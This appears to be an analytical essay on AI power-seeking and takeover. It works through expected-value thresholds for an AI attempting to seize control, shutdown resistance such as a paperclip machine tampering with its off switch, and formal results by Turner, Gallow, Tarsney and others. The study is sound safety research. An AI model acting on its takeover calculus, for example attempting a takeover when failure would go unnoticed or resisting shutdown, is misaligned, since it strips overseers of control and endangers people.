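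LeCun's remark holds for what Yudkowsky called once-off goals, such as delivering one cup, as long as the robot can tell that it has finished. It also applies only after the cup is delivered. Before then, power is still useful to the robot, and how much it would risk to get power depends on how much that power would improve its chances of making the delivery.

### Four goals

Suppose an AI can either stay within the limits people set for it or try to seize control of everything it might need. Let V be the value it expects if it stays within limits, and W the value it expects after a successful attempt. Assume that a failed attempt yields nothing, that trying uses up nothing, and that value is linear in output, so two million paperclips are worth exactly twice as much as one million. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the AI does better by trying when

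pW > V, which means p > V/W.

Here are four goals, all equally narrow, with some invented but not unreasonable numbers:

| Goal | Value within limits | Value after seizing control | Attempt pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup of coffee | 0.99 | 0.9999 | about 0.9901 |
| Exactly a million paperclips | 0.9 | 0.9999 | about 0.9001 |
| As many paperclips as possible by Friday | 1 million | 2 million | 0.5 |
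| As many paperclips as possible for ever | 1 | 1 million | 0.000001 |

A finished cup of coffee is worth 1 to the robot and an unfinished one 0, so the value of each option is the probability that it delivers the coffee. Taking control would raise that probability by less than one percentage point, while a failed attempt would reduce it to nearly zero. The robot should therefore try to take control only if it is more than about 99.01% sure of success. This calculation favors the attempt, because it ignores how late the coffee would be.

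Making the million paperclips might take a year, and the firm could go bankrupt before the machine finishes. The machine therefore has more room to improve its chance of success, and it would accept a somewhat greater risk to do so.

Suppose it is Monday morning, the AI's deadline is the end of Friday, and the plant makes 200,000 paperclips a day. Seizing control would take four days and leave the AI one day with ten times the capacity. If it took five days, the AI would have no reason to try, however likely it was to succeed.

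An AI whose goal is to make paperclips for ever should try to dominate humans even if its chance of success is barely above one in a million. It would almost certainly fail, but success would produce so many paperclips that the expected number is still higher than from a lifetime of good behaviour.

An AI with a bounded goal can still have reason to attempt a takeover that will probably fail. Suppose Minsky's machine has a 0.1 chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis with its laboratory's computers and a 0.8 chance with all the computers on Earth. It would serve its goal better by trying to seize them if the attempt had more than a one in eight chance of success. A bound limits what the AI can gain from power, but this makes people much safer only if the AI is already likely to reach its goal without taking over.

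The AI's choice also depends on what happens if it fails. If a failed attempt leaves it with some value F, it does better by trying when p > (V − F)/(W − F). If people never notice failed attempts and the coffee still arrives on time, F equals V, and any chance of success is enough. So whether the AI tries depends heavily on people's ability to catch failed attempts.

### When success is nearly certain

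A sufficiently powerful AI might exceed even a threshold of 99.01%. If the coffee robot had a 0.999 chance of seizing control, trying would be worth 0.999 × 0.9999, or about 0.9989, against 0.99 for staying within limits. A robot that always takes the better option would take over the world to deliver one cup of coffee. But it would stay within limits if the takeover delayed the coffee enough to lower its value by a hundredth. So for a modest goal, a takeover is worthwhile only if it is almost certain to succeed and takes almost no effort.

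In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that people too often conclude that an AI will seek power just because power would be useful to it. On his account, the AI must also be able to plan and consider rogue options, and it must care about consequences over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Seeking power must also be the better choice overall, which depends on how satisfied the AI is with its best alternative, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be.

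His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under another name. We can add some numbers. Say that her present life is worth 10 to her, the money and the new life are worth 30, her dislike of lying and stealing takes away 15, and getting caught is worth −20. Stealing is then worth

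0.5 × (30 − 15) + 0.5 × (−20) = −2.5,

so she stays honest. If she were certain to succeed, it would be worth 15, and she would steal.

Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic argument for AI takeover assumes an AI in the position of the second employee. If a superintelligence can take over very easily and in many different ways, it needn't worry about failure, and it can probably find a way that doesn't involve anything it strongly dislikes doing. Seeing some advantage in having taken over is then enough to motivate it. If the AI can't take over so easily, one has to look at its other options and motives in detail, which he thinks writers on AI risk have tended to neglect.

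Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have this much power if AI capabilities grew very fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Many slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then, and the superintelligence's developers could use some of them to guard it. He is less hopeful about avoiding a situation where several AIs could together disempower humanity if they chose to.

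### Never quite certain

An AI with a bounded goal might still seek resources without limit, because it can never be perfectly certain that it has met the goal. Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that John Danaher quotes in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI that has made a million paperclips should never assign a probability of exactly zero to having failed, since its senses and memory might be wrong. If extra paperclips do no harm, it should keep making them in case it has miscounted. If its goal is exactly a million, it can keep counting them. Bostrom imagines it building an enormous computer to look for obscure ways in which it might have failed.

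The gains from recounting are tiny. Suppose that after one count the AI assigns a probability of 0.0001 to having made a mistake, and that each recount, with any corrections it leads to, removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.00009 to the expected value, and the second adds 0.000009. Every recount adds something, but the total gain can't exceed 0.0001 however many times the AI recounts.

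Whether such a small gain could lead to a takeover depends on what the AI would lose by failing. If people would respond to a failed attempt by melting the paperclips down, and the AI's goal requires the paperclips to keep existing, it should seize the world's computers only if it is more than 99.99% sure of success. But if its goal was only to have made a million at some point, nobody can undo that, and it has almost nothing to lose. It would presumably do the quiet checks first, because a failed attempt might end them. Once those ran out, even a very small chance of a better check would make an attempt worthwhile. This is awkward for LeCun, because an AI that has completed its goal has hardly any reason to hold back, even if it also has hardly any reason to go on.

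Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a superintelligence that wanted only to paint one particular car red could still use energy to make extra sure the car was red.

People with a plane to catch don't keep rechecking the front door, because they want other things more than a little extra certainty that it's locked. The AI in these examples has only one goal, so it has no reason to stop checking. Even a slight reason to stop would outweigh such small gains in certainty, and researchers have looked for ways to give an AI such a reason.

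### Good enough

An agent satisfices if it accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Danaher describes two ways to apply this to the paperclip machine. Its makers could ask for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips, but the AI could still doubt that the total fell within it. Or they could tell it to stop once it is 95% sure of having met the target. This gives it a stopping point, but Bostrom replied that the AI might not reach 95% in a way people would find natural.

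The LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer might even turn itself into a maximiser. The satisficer in the post accepts any plan whose expected yield reaches its target. A maximiser always picks the plan with the highest expected yield, so becoming one can be an easy way to reach the target.

A commenter illustrated this with a game show. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips receives eight if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and if it refuses those, it gets ten. It knows that it would accept the nine, because nine is good enough. Its expected winnings are therefore

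½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for the ten and could expect nine. The satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself before the show begins. This depends on its making one decision at a time. If it could commit to a whole strategy in advance, it would have no need to rewrite itself, but in this game it would still play exactly as a maximiser does.

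A satisficer could also build a separate maximiser. Suppose it needs nine paperclips, and the quickest way to get them is to build a small machine that gathers steel and makes as many paperclips as it can. The satisficer has its nine within a minute, but the machine keeps making them, and the satisficer has no reason to switch it off.

Another commenter suggested that a satisficer might prefer to make very modest demands, because people would be more likely to agree to them than to a takeover. But a harmful plan can also meet the target, as in the Bit Universe, so the outcome depends on how the satisficer chooses among the plans that meet it.

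The definition also has the odd consequence that the satisficer would accept a gamble that almost certainly yields nothing. One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, which is enough for it to accept. The commenter who noticed this proposed giving no value to paperclips beyond the ninth, which makes the gamble practically worthless. But the agent would then be maximising a bounded quantity, the expected number of paperclips up to nine, so it would again have a reason to keep counting them.

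A satisficer still has a utility function, but stops once it reaches a level that is good enough. Researchers on the SatisfIA project want to remove the utility function. The project's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations, so they have nothing to maximize. The researchers first modified algorithms that learn from rewards, but they ran into problems with the learning itself and switched to agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. This may make their approach hard to apply to current AI systems, which get most of their behaviour from learning.

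### Impact, deadlines and risk

Another approach is to make the AI count its side effects as a loss. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, a reader proposed limiting how much matter an AI may move or how much energy it may use. Even a very small penalty would end the checking. If the penalty for the energy used in each recount were 0.00001, the first recount would still be worthwhile because it gains 0.00009, but the AI would skip the second because it gains only 0.000009, less than the penalty. The hard part is defining a penalty that also covers the energy used by machines the AI builds and people it hires.

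A second reader suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". The reader argued that an AI that couldn't understand this condition probably couldn't understand the request for ten paperclips either. That is a fair point, but an AI could understand the condition without giving it weight. The same distinction applies to GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer.

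Deadlines seem more promising. If the job is to have a million paperclips ready by Friday, nothing the AI finds out on Saturday can change whether it succeeded. The specific date matters because an AI told to fetch coffee as soon as possible could fetch it and then keep checking indefinitely that it had. Carlsmith mentions an AI that has ten minutes to finish some code and would benefit from more computing power, but doesn't have time to hack into anything and make use of it.

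An AI that must make a million paperclips every year has more reason to protect itself, like the robot with a year of coffee to deliver, but it also has a reason not to provoke people. Taking over the Earth to recount this year's paperclips might start a conflict that ruins next year's production. Such a conflict is surely more likely than a counting mistake that survived several thousand recounts. This suggests that the AI wouldn't take over just to check its count, but it is much less reassuring if the AI expects people to interfere with next year's production anyway.

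The reading-group guide also mentions risk aversion. Suppose the AI values its paperclips by the number of digits after the first, so that a million are worth 6 and a million million are worth 12. If failure leaves it with a single paperclip, worth 0, it should try to seize control only if its chance of success is above 6/12, or one half. If value were proportional to the number of paperclips, as in the table above, it would try at a chance of one in a million.

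Caution discourages an AI from seizing control only if doing so is riskier than obeying. A cautious AI that thinks people are quite likely to switch it off may find obedience riskier. And when a takeover is almost certain to succeed, caution gives the AI little reason to hold back.

### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Thornley has proposed an agent that would let people switch it off even if its goal were open-ended. He starts from a theorem he published in 2024. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem concerns an agent that can make it more or less likely that someone presses its shutdown button. It rests on six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. If an agent that meets these assumptions prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button to what it expects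 when somebody does, it will reliably try to stop people from pressing it. Even a very slight preference is enough, because the agent loses nothing by tampering in this model.

Thornley's solution is to give the agent no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, while it still prefers more paperclips to fewer when it compares two futures of the same length. The lack of preference Thornley has in mind is different from indifference. Someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a cook usually still can't decide if the cook's job pays £10 a year more, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would now choose to cook.

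Suppose the paperclip machine is equally likely to be switched off tonight, after making 10 paperclips, or on Sunday, after making 70. It can tamper with its switch, which uses one paperclip's worth of steel and cuts the chance of a shutdown tonight from 0.5 to 0.01.

| | Paperclips if it stops tonight | Paperclips if it stops on Sunday | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 70 | 40 |
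| Tamper with it | 9 | 69 | 68.4 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses by the last column, so it tampers. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for shutdown tonight and shutdown on Sunday. Tampering loses a paperclip in both cases, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

The agent might still seek power for other purposes. If stealing steel would double its output both by tonight and by Sunday, it would steal the steel. People could switch it off, but only if they noticed the theft in time.

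Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the AI worse at its work. This solution could do so, because an AI that gives up nothing to avoid being switched off wouldn't give up even one paperclip for a cover to stop its off button from being pressed by accident. Thorstad says that whether the solution is worth the loss in performance depends on how strongly AIs would resist shutdown without it.

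### What training produces

All these designs assume that builders can choose what an AI wants. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect an AI to have a mixture of strange wants, at least one of them open-ended. They compare this mixture to a person's wants. A diver whose equipment fails will fight for oxygen, but hardly anyone stockpiles it at home. People's wish for wealth or for a better world is much harder to satisfy. If even one want in the mixture can't be satisfied, the mixture as a whole can't be either.

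They argue that one open-ended want is therefore enough to make an AI prefer to use all the resources it can get. A want that it could never be certain of having fulfilled would have the same effect, as would a wish to defend something until the end of time. The more complicated its wants are, the more likely it is that at least one is of this kind. They add that even an AI that could be satisfied might need a vast amount, such as a whole galaxy.

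The argument about sums is correct, but it shows only that the AI would always have some use for more. How much the AI would risk to get more depends on how strong its open-ended want is. Suppose its bounded wants are worth at most 1 in total, and it can expect 0.99 while staying within limits and 0.9999 after seizing control. Its open-ended want adds a small amount w for each unit of output, and the AI can produce one unit within limits and a million after seizing control.

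| Value of each unit of the open-ended want (w) | Attempt pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.9901 |
| One billionth | about 0.989 |
| One millionth | about 0.495 |
| One thousandth | about 0.001 |

An AI with a very faint open-ended want behaves almost like the coffee robot, because if it tried to dominate humans and failed, it would also lose everything else it wants. As the open-ended want gets stronger, the AI soon becomes reckless. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with a superintelligence that would be very likely to succeed, for which even a faint want can be enough reason to try.

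An AI with several goals might also have some that favour humans. Thorstad points out that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together, since the others might include respecting what people want. Many goals would also be much harder to achieve after a catastrophe. Predicting what the AI will do requires knowing its goals and how much weight each has, and neither side can say much about that yet.

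Researchers also disagree about whether training would produce an open-ended goal at all. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026), Jemal Young suggests three ways it might. Developers might train a capable model on tasks that have no end. They might reward it for a running total, with no final reward and no penalty for taking longer. Or a model trained on bounded tasks might develop an open-ended objective that happened to do well on them. Young thinks this last possibility is very unlikely, because the objective would have to do better than simpler habits and persist despite any penalty for wasted computation.

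A commenter replied that many training objectives have no natural end. A model trained to be helpful, for instance, can always be more helpful. Young answered that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine", and that there is so far no empirical support for the idea that an AI would become a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty. This is good evidence about present models but weaker evidence about AIs that work on a project for years, because a chatbot that stops after answering a question has had little opportunity to do anything else.

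Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs whose goals have no time limit. But people will want AIs that can help a company grow over the next five years or manage a retirement portfolio. He also thinks a goal with no time limit could arise by accident, for example if a model trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

Some misaligned AIs may want quite modest things. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that misalignment in current systems increasingly looks like a wish to do well in training and evaluations. Another Redwood essay notes that a "motivation", as the essay uses the word, can be as small as a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code, and doesn't imply a coherent long-term goal.

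Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that if an AI only wants a high score from a grader, its developers could give it one. In Carlsmith's terms, this makes the AI more satisfied with its best alternative to going rogue. Redwood admits that the AI might then try less hard, or that more ambitious misaligned goals might become its main motive. It also doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely, because there would still be a high risk of an AI vastly more powerful than humanity taking control. An AI that expected to get its high score 99% of the time could still do slightly better by seizing the grader, if it was almost certain to succeed.

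## How general the pull towards power is

Whether an AI would gain by seizing power depends on its goal, and nobody can yet predict which goals training will produce. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that a very wide range of goals would give an agent a reason to seek power. Later researchers have tried to prove similar claims about agents whose goals are unknown, which required them to define power and decide how to count goals.

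Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, while the right door lets the agent pick any one of outcomes B, C and D. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the best, so the best outcome is behind the right door three times in four. If there were 99 outcomes behind the right door, it would be 99 times in 100.

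The shape of the distribution makes no difference. The agent also doesn't have to value having options, since it will pick one outcome and never use the others. If A is shutdown, an agent that places no special value on survival will still avoid it three times in four, because shutdown is only one of the four outcomes it might prefer most.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this reasoning to Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot. The agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. The agent always acts to maximise its total discounted reward.

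They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. We subtract R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The average runs over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

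Suppose each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent stays forever in the outcome it picks. State A then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The room behind the right door has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If we knew that the agent wanted only A, A would have as much POWER as any state could. Turner and colleagues therefore take a reward function and assign its numbers to the states in every possible order. If the rewards for A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them. Six of them put the 3 on A, and 18 put it behind the right door. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

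This gives "most reward functions" a precise and rather weak meaning. Right is better than left for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour right as favour left. The proof pairs each permutation that favours left with its own partner that favours right, obtained by swapping the rewards of A and B. The permutations that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right. The same argument works in larger environments if swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set of options into part of the larger one.

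Goals that are easy to satisfy show how weak "most" can be. Suppose three of the four outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and the other is worth 0. If the 0 falls on A, the agent goes right. In the other three permutations it can get a 1 behind either door, so it is indifferent. More permutations still favour right than left, but only by one to none. An agent with a bounded goal that it can meet in many ways may be similarly indifferent.

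### Shutdown and detours

Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future, and so only about where they end up. If such an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, it tends not to end up in any particular one. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it.

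One example is the video game Pac-Man, at a moment when going left means running into a ghost. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

Even if power is the ability to achieve goals, it doesn't follow that an agent would seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, north is the best first step only a third of the time, because most agents can reach what they want more directly by going north-east.

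All this concerns agents that act optimally in an environment they can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relax the requirement that agents act optimally. They call a decision procedure retargetable if, roughly, changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. They prove that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, and find that many decision procedures are retargetable, including some that learn by interacting with an environment.

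### Goals that come from training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that learned its goal in training and then meets a new situation. Many goals fit the training data equally well but lead to different choices in the new situation.

For example, suppose the agent can shut down or go to a workbench where it can stay for ever. Neither option came up in training, so we can swap their rewards without affecting how well the goal fits the training data. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, whereas the agent collects the shutdown reward only once.

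| Reward for shutdown | Reward per step at the workbench | Total at the workbench | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | Shuts down |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | Goes to the workbench |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | Goes to the workbench |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | Goes to the workbench |

With rewards of 20 and 1, the agent shuts down, but it avoids shutdown if the two rewards are swapped. With rewards of 5 and 1, it avoids shutdown in either order. So if the discount factor γ is high enough, more goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown than to accept it.

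The rewards in this example are all positive. If the workbench were worth −1 per step, the agent's total reward for staying there would be −10, and it would rather shut down even at a reward of −5. The argument also treats all goals that fit the training data alike, while real training might be far more likely to produce some than others.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would have random desires. He assumes that we expect Sia to value every possible world equally, and that Sia is as likely to value any world a given amount more than we expect as the same amount less. He also assumes that we can't infer how much Sia values some worlds from how much it values others.

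It follows that in a one-off decision, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one. Suppose we reverse all of Sia's desires, so that every world it liked more than we expected becomes one it likes less by the same amount. The reversed desires are just as probable as the originals, and they reverse Sia's ranking of the two acts. So if Sia faces a single decision about whether to acquire some computers, it is as likely to acquire them as not. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think Sia is more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources, technology or greater intelligence.

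Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble averages the values of several worlds, so it is usually less extreme than the value of a single world. An act with a certain result is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of his illustrations, the chances that Sia chooses each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

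Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if the values of the outcomes all come from the same distribution, the best one involves keeping its desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This needn't conflict with Gallow's calculation, which concerns how often an agent that judges by its present desires would want to keep them.

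Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that allow for more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait to see a different prize tomorrow. With four days of prizes, this has the same structure as the two-door problem, and Sia waits on the first day three times in four.

Gallow warns against overstating such biases. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they're still very unlikely to say it. A bias towards options that lead to further choices also isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only roulette can lead to further choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option,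 other things being equal.

The even odds in the Russian roulette example are less reassuring than they sound, because they apply only to a comparison between two particular plans. Suppose Sia has 100 equally promising plans, and 90 of them start with buying a workshop, because a workshop has 90 different uses. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but there is a 90% chance that the best of all 100 starts with buying the workshop. Gallow's prize example works in the same way, so he and Turner and colleagues disagree less about the mathematics than about whether survival and resources open up more plans than they close off. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow added that actions which open up more plans may also leave more to chance, and that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion.

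### Useful things and bank robbery

Many things would be useful to an agent, but it has no good reason to pursue them. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

Thorstad turns this into a distinction between three claims, which he thinks writers on AI risk often run together:

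- Goal Realization: several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Even Goal Realization isn't entirely straightforward. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that reasoning like Bostrom's needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of two existing kinds of account supports the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

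Thorstad uses money to show how much the three claims differ. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive a salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples, but says he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity, partly because anyone who tried would probably fail, but Thorstad thinks most people also find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

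An AI would have to care very little about the consequences to accept disempowering humanity as a way to gain power. The bank example depends on Thorstad having several values, whereas a machine that cared only about paperclips would have no other values to restrain it. Thorstad answers that nobody has given enough reason to expect such a machine.

Thorstad points out that misalignment can be trivial. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten humanity. A catastrophe requires much worse misalignment. The AI might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might value some other goal so much that achievable progress on it could outweigh the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping". For example, an AI might count disempowering humanity as a loss of a billion and each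 paperclip as a gain of one. This AI cares about people quite a lot, but it would still disempower them to make two billion paperclips.

AIs have picked up goals that nobody intended. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees in a place with many trees, and in new environments it kept chopping as fast as it could until it had deforested them. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that AIs trained on a much broader range of situations are less likely to make such mistakes. He adds that no known example comes close to the degree of error that a catastrophe would require. The key collector still shows that training can produce a narrow goal by accident, though this system was far too weak to do any harm with it.

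### What a count of goals can predict

Thorstad has a further objection to the theorems. Suppose he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values the results at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to permute these values, 18 put the highest value on a crime, the same count as in the two-door example. But nobody would conclude that Thorstad nearly became a criminal, or that adding more crimes to the list would make him more dangerous. We learn little about him from counting permutations, because his upbringing and his ability to learn about morality made some values far more likely than others.

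Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that we should expect power-seeking from an arbitrary reward function only if we have no other information, and that we do have some, since designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that avoiding the bad permutations of a reward function may still be hard. Krakovna and Kramar's argument is somewhat more informative because it counts only goals that fit the training data, but it still counts goals rather than estimating how likely each one is.

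The comparison with the old lady is less convincing as a reason to expect AIs to behave well. Thorstad writes that a superintelligence could be far from perfect at moral learning and still reliably conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. But it might not act on that conclusion, since an AI can understand what people value without valuing it.

His other example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each of them the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the options elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we replaced A with 97 different dreams in the two-door example, the best outcome would be a dream 97 times in 100.

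If agents really would go to Dreamland, we could make AIs safe by telling them about it. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but points out that it also undermines the original argument about shutdown, which relied on shutdown being only one state among many.

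Dreamland poses a particular problem for applying the theorems to narrow goals. A paperclip machine gives the same value to any two worlds with the same number of paperclips. If B, C and D always contain the same number of paperclips, the machine treats them as one outcome, and the chance that it prefers the right door falls from three in four to one in two. A narrow goal ignores most of the differences between possible worlds, so we can't predict much by counting worlds. The machine has a reason to want steel because it can make paperclips out of it, but we know that only because we know its goal.

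### Tarsney's partial defence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks that there is still some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a finite series of choices and chance events, ending in one of at least three outcomes. Its utility function is random in the following sense:

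- Exchanging utilities between outcomes never makes the utility function more or less probable.
- Every range of possible utilities has some chance of occurring.
- The agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. The conditions are meant to represent complete ignorance about what the agent wants, except that it wants something.

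In each position, the agent can choose among a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. Tarsney says an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and he offers several definitions of "wider". The simplest is inclusion, where one position offers every lottery that another does, plus at least one more. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the position with the extra lotteries. This roughly covers survival, because a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing. It also covers free information, which the agent can always ignore.

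A stricter definition requires the better position to extend the agent's options in every direction. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes with a probability of 1/3 each, and extra computing power would let it move up to 0.1 of the probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers one outcome to another gains from this, so a random agent will almost certainly want the computing power. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to it, its expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.6. It would accept a risk of up to one in six that trying to get the computing power leaves it with the worst outcome, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

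Tarsney admits that real choices rarely look like this, because nearly all of them open up some options and close off others. To compare more positions, he allows outcomes to be swapped, much as Turner and colleagues do. But an agent with more power in this sense may be no better off. Suppose one machine serves coffee with probability 1/2, tea with probability 1/3 and water with probability 1/6. A second machine has two buttons. One gives the same odds with coffee and tea swapped, and the other gives tea with probability 2/3 and coffee and water with probability 1/6 each. The second machine offers more lotteries, but only agents that prefer tea to coffee will choose it, and a random agent is just as likely to prefer coffee. Tarsney restores better than even odds that a random agent will prefer the larger set by also requiring that set to extend beyond the swapped lotteries in every direction.

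Any such definition has limits. Suppose there are four outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. A boost lets it set the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. The table gives two agents' expected utility from a veto, a boost and absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain.

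| | Veto | Boost | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| One outcome is worth 1, and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, because it only wants to avoid one bad outcome. The agent that is hard to please prefers the boost. We can't say which position gives an agent more power, in a sense that would predict its choice, unless we know something about its goal. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can work for all random agents. An AI with a bounded goal that many outcomes would satisfy is like the agent that is easy to please. It mostly wants to stop people from spoiling a good outcome, which is closer to blocking the off switch than to ruling people.

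Absolute power avoids the problem, since no agent can do better than choosing any outcome it likes. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks we can predict more about AIs that have a good chance of getting such power. Most of them would find it tempting, unless seeking it would mean giving up a great deal or they already had very good prospects. The agent that is easy to please already has such prospects, because a veto gives it everything it wants.

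He expects the theory to be much less informative if future AIs operate in a world like ours, with many powerful parties. Even the most powerful people today can't get close to absolute power. Trying to get more is risky, and it rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

Tarsney also remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, which is a fair response to anyone who finds Gallow's even odds comforting. But we most need to know how likely an AI would be to seek power if it would probably fail and would lose a lot by failing. Tarsney says that to work this out, we would need a well-motivated account of which goals the AI might have and what it would be risking.

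### Control over humans

None of these theorems includes humans. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Thorstad argues that the results on shutdown might help explain why an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist being turned off, but not why it would try to disempower humanity in the first place, since keeping its options open would also help an agent that wanted to save the whales.

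Thorstad is right about what Turner and colleagues have proved. But resisting shutdown is already an escape from control, even if the AI doesn't intend to act against humanity in any other way. Whether it leads to dominance depends on what people do next.

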